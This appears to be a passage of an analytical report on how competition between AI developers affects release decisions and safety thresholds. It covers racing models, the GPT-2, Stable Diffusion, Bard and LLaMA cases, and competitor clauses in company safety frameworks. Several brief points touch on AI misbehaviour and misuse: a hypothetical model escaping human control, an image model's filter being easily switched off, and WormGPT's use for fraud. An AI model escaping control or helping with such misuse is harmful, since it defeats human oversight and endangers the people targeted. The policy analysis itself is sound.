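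With five developers the figures fall to 4.5 and 32 percent, so two developers is the worst case. Armstrong and colleagues mostly found the opposite, because the two models differ on whose carelessness can cause the disaster. In their model a losing team does no harm, so a team with many rivals can be careless with little harm to itself. In Polborn's model any developer can cause the catastrophe. The catastrophe is just as bad for that developer however many rivals it has, but a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than one. Polborn's model is probably closer to the present AI market, in which several companies sell comparable systems at once.

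The result depends on one developer's caution being useless once another is reckless. That is plausible for a catastrophe that any single system can cause, but it does not fit harms such as bad medical advice, where a cautious company still protects its own customers.

### The rush to release

Companies can also compete by choosing when to release. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose systems get better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, 70 percent in the main example. A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay in earning money. This is earlier than the best time for society, 2.64, because the firm ignores some of the harm. With a rival, going first becomes worthwhile at 0.38, when the system has reached about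 32 percent of its possible quality, compared with 91 percent at 2.40.

Qi asserts that both firms release at 0.38, but an earlier lemma in the same paper rules out a joint early release. If both released at 0.38, each would get half the market and a payoff of about 0.15, whereas a firm that let its rival release first and followed at 2.40 would get 0.21. These payoffs fit better with one firm releasing at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. That would still lower the effective threshold if one release were enough to cause the harm.

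Qi uses the same model to argue against compulsory waiting periods. If a firm must freeze its system while a regulator reviews it, the firm will submit it earlier and release a worse system on the same date. A minimum quality standard avoids this, because a firm can't meet it by submitting early. The argument assumes that firms release jointly, which is doubtful, and that they must freeze their systems during review. Qi accepts that a delay would improve quality if firms could keep working during that time.

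In *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition can make firms release either too early or too late. Each of two firms can release its system immediately, or test it for one period and then release it if the tests find no danger. A firm with the whole market earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe system and makes a liability payment for an unsafe one. Firms that release together share the profit or the liability. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

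Suppose the tests are perfect, the two systems have exactly the same flaws, the chance that they are unsafe is 55 percent, and the liability payment is 1. The high risk keeps the arithmetic simple, and with a larger liability payment the same pattern appears at much lower risks. If both firms wait, each expects to earn 0.225, and if both release at once, each expects 0.175. They would be better off waiting, but what they do depends on the first mover's later share:

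- **60 percent:** each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does.
- **70 percent:** each does better by copying its rival. If the rival waits, waiting earns 0.225 and rushing 0.215. If the rival rushes, waiting earns 0.135 and rushing 0.175.
- **80 percent:** each does better by rushing, whatever its rival does.

Choi and colleagues attribute the kind of rush possible at 70 percent to "fear of missing out", where each firm rushes only if it expects the other to. When tests are good, similar technologies make the problem worse, because if one system is safe the other probably is too, so the firms are more likely to end up sharing a market.

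If tests are poor, similarity can have the opposite effect. Each firm has a reason to wait for its rival's release to show whether the technology is safe, and both may wait longer than is best for them jointly. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. That assumption fits hosted AI systems better than open-weight ones.

### When competition leaves the bar alone

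A large lead helps a developer stay cautious only if the developer knows it has one, and only until others catch up. A developer that overestimates its rivals may cut its precautions even when it has time to spare, as the American bomb project suggests.

Liability can make rushing unprofitable. In the 80 percent case above, raising the payment from 1 to 1.4 is enough to make both firms wait. For a single developer, Choi and colleagues calculate the best payment as *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit to consumers, both measured against the firm's profit. If the harm is 100 times the profit and consumers gain four times the profit, the payment should be 20. The payment is lower than the harm because the firm doesn't collect all the benefits of release either. Even with a well-chosen payment, each firm may still gain by beating its rival, so Choi and colleagues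 also recommend reducing first-mover advantages. A company can't pay out more than it owns, which weakens liability most for the largest catastrophes.

Customers who care about reliability can weaken the advantage of releasing first, because they will switch to a better product. In Qi's example, cutting the first mover's share from 70 to 55 percent moves the earliest worthwhile release from 0.38 to about 1.05. Their pressure helps only with flaws that customers notice and dislike. A company choosing a coding assistant, for example, has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon.

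A developer may take extra risks even when most of the harm would fall on itself. Stafford and colleagues examined a version of their model where a disaster hurts only the state that deploys the technology. The states no longer had a reason to deploy early to stop a reckless rival, but the reward for winning still led them to take extra risks. For example, the American armed forces moved rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, and aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

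### From models to companies

The calculations show what follows if developers have certain aims and choices, but they don't show that any AI company has lowered its deployment threshold. Showing that would require evidence that precautions delay a release, that releasing early brings an advantage, and that the company cut its precautions because of a rival.

An early-mover advantage has reasonable support. Choi and colleagues point out that a company with more users gets more data for improving its model, that customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits, and that a better model can help build the next one. They also cite economists who think the data advantage may be weak where learning soon levels off.

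There is less evidence about safety. xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models between 12 and 24 November 2025, which Qi treats as confirmation of the racing model. But companies could also release at similar times because they adopt the same techniques or get new chips together. Qi adds that Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI that December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major tests, and moved resources to speed up the next release. This shows that OpenAI reacts to its rivals, but not that it accepted more danger. Reports from industry sources that companies overruled employees who wanted to delay releases are more relevant, though Qi doesn't identify the sources. The strongest evidence would be an internal record of a company shortening a planned safety test after a competitor's announcement.

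Precise records of this kind are rare even for the atomic bomb. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk an explosion setting fire to the atmosphere or the ocean. He later set a limit of about three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly below it. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the main danger was that the physicists had the wrong model. Compton's change of mind fits the theory of racing, but the calculations may also have reassured him.

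### The race to the top

Competition might also raise safety standards. Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a leading developer adopts stricter practices, shows that it can still make money, and so puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. The pressure could come from customers, from researchers choosing where to work, or from governments that ask why other companies can't match the best one. Like Anthropic's warning about less careful rivals, this argument suits the company's interests.

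In the Toulouse model, when the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market, each firm will wait if it expects the other to, so one firm's believable promise to wait could be enough to hold both back. At 80 percent the promise fails, because the rival earns 0.26 by releasing alone and only 0.225 by waiting. Qi argues that safety commitments can delay releases if rivals can see them and breaking them hurts the company, but that announcements alone change nothing.

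Published safety policies are weak evidence of a race to the top, since a policy takes little effort to write and a company may adopt one because a government asked for it. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying or restricting a valuable product after a competitor had done so, particularly if the company was behind at the time and no law required it. If one release can spread a capability to everyone, the example must also influence the least cautious developer.

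## 2019 to 2023: early models withheld, then copied

OpenAI tried to set an example of caution on 14 February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses its researchers feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and abusive social media posts. OpenAI also withheld the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages, and published only a version of the model about a twelfth of the size.

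OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first, and that the delay would give the field time to discuss what to publish. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

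In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions with time in between to study their effects. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the method. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, while selected research partners could study the full model. It released the full model to the public on 5 November, as the technology news site Synced (2019) reported.

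### The copies of GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. The software company Hugging Face held back its large version, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with a similar model called Grover. This is more restraint than the simplest version of the unilateralist's curse would predict, because that version assumes each group judges independently. These groups had all heard OpenAI's reasons, and some openly copied its approach. OpenAI found it difficult to talk with other groups because the conversations concerned proprietary systems and it often didn't know whom to contact.

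Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in late August, days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted Grover's code, collected their own set of web pages and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, some of it provided by Google. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

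The students argued that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that withholding it achieved little. Joliot-Curie's group had reasoned similarly about fission in 1939. The students also argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so keeping them private hindered detection.

The second argument has some support. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), the students' dataset helped Facebook develop its language model RoBERTa. OpenAI built its detector of GPT-2 text on RoBERTa.

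The students released a full-size model about ten weeks before OpenAI did, but this doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's plans. In November OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule so it could test staged release in full.

### A student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had nearly published a copy two months earlier. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted in June 2019, he wrote that he would release his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project, with free computing from Google.

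OpenAI staff talked with him for an hour but didn't convince him. He changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI. The argument that persuaded him was that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and by then researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns, even when those concerns turned out to be wrong. This had little to do with the dangers of GPT-2 itself.

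Deliberation worked in this case, but the case was not a demanding one, because Leahy's copy was poor. In *Addendum*, he compared the two models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. His model scored 44 on one test set where GPT-2 scored 19, and 109 on another where GPT-2 scored 9. He suspected that it wrote less well than the smallest version OpenAI had already published, and he called his decision mostly symbolic.

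He also had no investors or customers to lose, and he later dropped his opposition to publishing models. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. From March 2021 the group published the weights of a series of similar models.

### What OpenAI found about misuse

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no working code or actual cases. It admitted that it could not know about every threat. It had also been looking for only nine months, and for most of that time the public had only the smaller versions.

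GPT-2 could have helped a propagandist. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07.

OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full one. This argument from marginal risk is easier to make at every step of a staged release, because the developer compares each version with the one it has already published, but a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

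The months of delay produced only a partial defence. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. If one post in a hundred is machine-written, and a detector catches 95 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the human ones, about five out of every six posts it flags were written by people.

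### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It feared people would use the system to make sexual or violent images and convincing fakes of real people, so it removed explicit pictures from the training data, blocked certain requests and put would-be users on a waiting list. In July it began inviting a million people from the list.

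On 22 August 2022 the London company Stability AI, working with academic researchers and another start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion. People could run it on a good home computer and switch off its filter for explicit images with a small change to the code. OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September.

The dates alone are not enough to conclude that Stable Diffusion forced OpenAI's September decision. OpenAI had started widening access a month before Stable Diffusion appeared, and it attributed the decision to better safety systems and what it had learned from early users. It also already had competition from Midjourney, another hosted image generator, which had opened to the public in July.

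OpenAI's system and Stable Diffusion produced pictures of broadly similar quality. But Stable Diffusion was better at producing the sexual images OpenAI had tried to prevent, since its training data included adult material and nobody monitored what people did with it on their own computers. Its makers couldn't correct this afterwards. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer can't make people install a safer version of an open model, and that malicious users have good reason to keep the old one.

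Some of the feared harm followed. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material from the internet, reported finding nearly 3,000 AI-generated images that broke British law on a single dark-web forum. It found that offenders mainly used openly available software, which they could run undetected. OpenAI's precautions kept its own service from adding much to this material, but couldn't prevent people from making it with other software. This is the clearest case from this period in which the least cautious developer determined whether a harmful capability became available.

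### ChatGPT and Google's response

Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 and kept it from the public, partly because it made false and offensive statements. In August 2022 the company let small numbers of people try it in a restricted app. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days.

At a staff meeting that December, Google's managers said the company had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did, so it had to move more conservatively. But in January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that an internal presentation proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept when releasing AI, and that the company was speeding up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on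 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

This is much better evidence of competitive pressure than two companies releasing models in the same month, because it directly concerns Google's tolerance for risk. Bloomberg reported in April that a manager had overruled staff reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready. The manager replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch. Even on her account, Google launched a product that some of its reviewers had advised against.

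ChatGPT made Google's caution expensive, but that caution still had a purpose because the main harm at issue, false answers, grows with the number of customers each company has. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, Bard, both went on to invent facts, and an error about a space telescope in Bard's first advertisement helped to wipe about $100 billion off the market value of Google's parent company in a day.

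In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues worried that such pressure would grow, because each careful company that became less cautious would lower the general standard and put more pressure on the rest. They thought ChatGPT's release had already increased hype and sped up AI development. Google's response fits the first step of that process. But Bard was a hosted product with a limited launch, so Google could still have withdrawn it.

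### The LLaMA leak

Meta took a middle course with LLaMA, a family of language models that it announced on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March someone posted a download link for them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Within about a week, programmers had the smallest version running on a laptop.

In this case, no rival had to build anything because Meta had in effect given every recipient the power to release the model. The recipient least willing to keep to the agreement decided for the rest. If a developer gives a model to 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Restricted access of this kind is a much weaker safeguard than hosting a model.

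Meta responded that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it still thought its approach balanced openness and responsibility. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to ask the company how it had assessed the risk of misuse. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

There were few reports of serious harm from the leaked weights in the following months, perhaps partly because alternatives already existed. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised in mid-2023 for writing fraudulent emails, was reportedly built on a model that EleutherAI had published two years earlier.

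### How long restraint lasted

For each system, the table gives the time from its first announcement until somebody else released it or a similar one.

| System withheld | Who held back | Who released, and when | Time | Was it comparable? | Did the feared harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | OpenAI | Brown students, late August 2019 | 6 months | Yes, on most text-prediction tests | OpenAI found no strong evidence by November 2019 |
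| DALL·E 2 | OpenAI, by waiting list | Stability AI, 22 August 2022 | 4½ months | Broadly, and less restricted | Yes, for sexual images |
| LaMDA | Google | OpenAI (ChatGPT, hosted), 30 November 2022 | 18 months | Roughly, as a chatbot | Partly: false answers were common |
| LLaMA | Meta, by application | An anonymous leaker, 3 March 2023 | 1 week | Identical | Little sign of it in the first months |

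Restraint accounts for only part of these delays. OpenAI did not hold back a finished ChatGPT for eighteen months, and the Brown students might have taken as long to copy GPT-2 if OpenAI had published only its code. LLaMA gives the clearest measure of the delay from restraint, and its restrictions held for a week.

Critics of withholding rightly cite the GPT-2 episode. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said that staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. Seven years later, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was still using the episode against AI companies, comparing it with Anthropic's decision to restrict a model in 2026.

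Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, conceded part of the criticism. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his view that well-founded predictions of AI harms tend to come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations from using its models, which is close to what it had feared in 2019. None had gained much of an audience.

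Clark had become warier of giving governments new powers based on such predictions, because governments rarely give powers back. He still supported the 2019 recommendation that governments should systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they spread.

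## 2023 to 2026: company safety pledges that depend on rivals

OpenAI worked out its release plan for GPT-2 as it went along. In September 2023 Anthropic tried to settle such decisions in advance with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level would require, such as filters against misuse and security to prevent theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

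A promise like this would hold a developer to its own safety bar whatever its rivals did, but Anthropic allowed for an exception from the start. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, quotes the wording. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. Even then, the company would act only in consultation with governments.

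In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception in a footnote to version 2.0. The exception now applied if a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because the extra risk from its models "would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. It no longer promised to consult governments first.

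Anthropic's reason for the exception had also changed. In 2023 it imagined using its own AI to help stop a catastrophe, but in 2024 it argued that its restraint would achieve little once someone else had been careless. The Brown students had made much the same argument for publishing their copy of GPT-2. A competitor clause is a passage that makes a company's safety requirements depend on its rivals.

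### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic justified the change by warning that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", and kept that admission in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

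Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before any rival forced it to. One argument for acting early is that a company that rewrites its rules just before a launch will seem to be doing so for that launch. But now nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept its promise under pressure.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. It had hoped that clear test results would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

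Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights as "currently not possible". A company with no rivals couldn't build that level of security either, but it could wait until somebody had worked out how.

Version 3.0 did not lower any of Anthropic's existing safeguards. The company still promises to maintain its current protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It moved a more demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft by states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

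*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, by Williams and Freund, points out that this reverses the starting point. The old policy started with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if its rivals were careless. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adds stronger ones if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because uncertainty is now a reason not to adopt the stronger safeguards rather than a reason to keep them.

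### What Anthropic promises in three situations

An appendix to version 3.4 lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them concern only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if developers normally achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold increase.

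| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
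| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Suppose Anthropic is developer A in the earlier example, B and C are careful, and D isn't. If D is about to build a highly capable model, A no longer has a clear lead and can't say that every competitor has contained the risk. This frees A from both promises before D releases anything. Even a careful competitor could have this effect if it kept its safety work secret.

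Unlike a simple promise to pause, the second promise keeps a company from being left behind, because the company waits only if the others do. A believable promise to wait can sometimes hold rivals back too, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. But every company has to be able to see that the others are waiting, and with several companies, one holdout can end the arrangement.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. It also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In the notes on version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It already had that freedom, and the statement doesn't oblige it to do anything.

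Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it believes AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but wants to go ahead partly because other developers pose that risk anyway. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, must approve it. These approvals are a meaningful check on the chief executive, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance can block the decision.

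### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI introduced a competitor clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model has High biological capability, for example, if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

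The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a system at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. After "rigorously" confirming this, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

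This is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which applied even if a rival was only on track to build a dangerous model. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism within a day. OpenAI also makes the judgements itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses decides, with oversight from a board committee.

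A less conspicuous passage of the framework also lets competitors influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework doesn't attach the four conditions to this step, so the group could judge weaker safeguards sufficient because a dangerous model was already available, without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal such a judgment.

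In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the 2025 clause presumably remained in force.

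### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or by implication. Four of the six did not justify this in detail. The table shows their frameworks as of that month.

| Company | Date of framework | How other developers' models affect the assessment |
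|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The company may lower security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the feared attack would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | The company considers what a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models |
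| Amazon | February 2025 | The company considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Google DeepMind had been more direct in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a warning that some measures have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. That warning can be true without justifying any company's decision to drop those measures.

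Meta's test may be the most permissive of these, although it is unclear how the company applies it. If Meta and D each have a model that could help a terrorist carry out the same attack, and D releases its model first, the attack could happen without Meta's model, so Meta's model no longer counts as critical. If both companies used this test and were about to release their models, each could cite the other's model, and neither company would be responsible under it.

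These passages spread quickly. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and the other five companies followed between February and April 2025. They may have copied one another or been responding to the same competition. OpenAI, at least, was reading its rivals' policies. It noted in its framework that Meta's policy had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and that its own new safety reports resembled Anthropic's.

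Companies have also raised standards by copying one another. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and reports that some companies now use filters like its own against biological weapons. The filters are better evidence of a race to the top than the frameworks, because filters cost money to run and hinder some legitimate users.

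### When another company's carelessness is an excuse

All these clauses rely on marginal, or added, risk. It is reasonable for companies to measure this, because a model that can explain only what is already in a library book adds very little danger. The same reasoning became central to decisions about open-weight models. The problem is using a competitor's model as the baseline.

Suppose D releases a dangerous model and A wants to relax its own safeguards. First, A has to find out whether D's model has the dangerous capability. Companies find this hard even with their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and D may exaggerate what its model can do. Then A must show that D's safeguards are weaker, although D may keep some of them secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which could help with both tasks, but a company that neglects safety is probably less willing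 to open its models to a competitor. There is also an incentive for A to conclude that D is careless, because doing so would save A money and time.

Even if A is right about D, A may still do harm by lowering its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues identify some conditions that must hold for misuse to stay at the same level. Malicious users must know that D's model can help them and be able to switch to it easily. If 1,000 people would misuse the capability and only 700 of them would find D's model and manage to run it, A's safeguards still stop the other 300. The two models must also be no more useful together than separately. This is unlikely, because models have different strengths, and an attacker can use each for the part of a task it does best.

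The excuse is even weaker for dangers that come from the AI itself, because D's carelessness doesn't make A's model any safer. If D's model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, and A releases another with an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. Similarly, a chatbot that worsens its users' mental illness is no less harmful to them because a rival has released one too.

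Courts have dealt with similar excuses. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could say the worker would have become ill even without working at its mine, but courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable. An AI company might be in a particularly weak position if it had recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and later weakened it because a competitor had none.

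Other industries compare new products with existing ones, but usually to stop standards from falling. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### How small increases add up

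Comparing each release with the riskiest one already available can also lower standards gradually. Suppose every developer may release a model that carries up to 10 percent more risk than the riskiest model on the market. If the first model has a risk of 1, the next can have a risk of 1.1 and the one after that 1.21. After ten more releases at the limit, the allowed risk is about 2.6 times the original, and after twenty it is about 6.7 times. Every developer can pass its own test throughout without anyone deciding that such a large risk is acceptable.

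The 10 percent figure is only an illustration. OpenAI allows changes that don't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, and Anthropic's old footnote referred to a "small" increase, but neither company gave a number. Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this process a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which a single careless company prompts many others to lower their safeguards at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of "risk creep".

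A fixed point of comparison would prevent this compounding. If every release had to stay within 10 percent of the first model's risk, the tenth could be no more than 1.1 times as risky as the first. Companies already use fixed dates for some purposes. OpenAI decides whether a model has High biological capability by how much it helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and one of Anthropic's thresholds for new biological weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed date, a developer can't call a model harmless just because others have released similar ones since. But the comparison becomes less realistic over time, so a developer might have to maintain expensive safeguards on a capability that anyone can download.

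OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it can partly do so. If the two models are equally capable and OpenAI judges the safeguards correctly, its new release will be less risky than its rival's, so it cannot be the riskiest on the market. If every company kept the same promise under those conditions, the riskiest model on the market would not get any riskier.

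The promise doesn't stop OpenAI from following a rival that makes no such promise. Suppose the rival always releases a model with 10 percent more risk than OpenAI's latest, and OpenAI responds with one that carries 5 percent less risk than the rival's. OpenAI's risk then rises by 4.5 percent each round and is 55 percent higher after ten rounds. The increase would stop if OpenAI's models always carried at least 9.1 percent less risk than the rival's, but OpenAI hasn't specified how much more protective it must be. If the rival instead adds 10 percent to the risk of its own previous model each time, no fixed margin would stop the rise. After ten rounds the rival's risk is 2.59 times the original and OpenAI's, at 5 percent less, is 2.46 times.

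Better safeguards also don't guarantee lower risk. If OpenAI's model could do 20 percent more harm than a rival's without safeguards, and its safeguards let through a 10 percent smaller share of harm than the rival's do, the model is still 8 percent riskier. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk should rule out such a release, as long as the company considers 8 percent a meaningful increase. Several releases can add to the total danger even when each is safer than the last.

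### Whether any company has used its clause

There is no public record of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. That is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI has to announce any formal change. In July 2026, Anthropic still described the situation it feared as hypothetical. At the other four companies, the comparison with rivals is part of the ordinary assessment of a model, so it could have influenced a decision without any public record.

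Anthropic has also had little need to blame its rivals, because it rates its own risks as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first report under the new policy. For each danger, it assessed both the marginal risk of the company's systems and the "absolute" risk, meaning the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The absolute measure is useful because a company can't excuse its own risk by pointing to a worse developer. The report rated the overall risk as very low for three of the four dangers, and as low, with substantial uncertainty, for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

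METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its argument that there was very little risk from models automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report in response. This matters for the competitor clauses because Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research. If the company misjudges whether a model has crossed that threshold, it may not notice that a promise applies.

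Anthropic has also rewritten the threshold more than once. In version 3.4, it specified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the beginning of runaway acceleration, which has been hard to define. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing a later report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), wrote that he took such documents "seriously" but no longer "literally". He expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to be cautious with an obviously risky model that technically stays below it.

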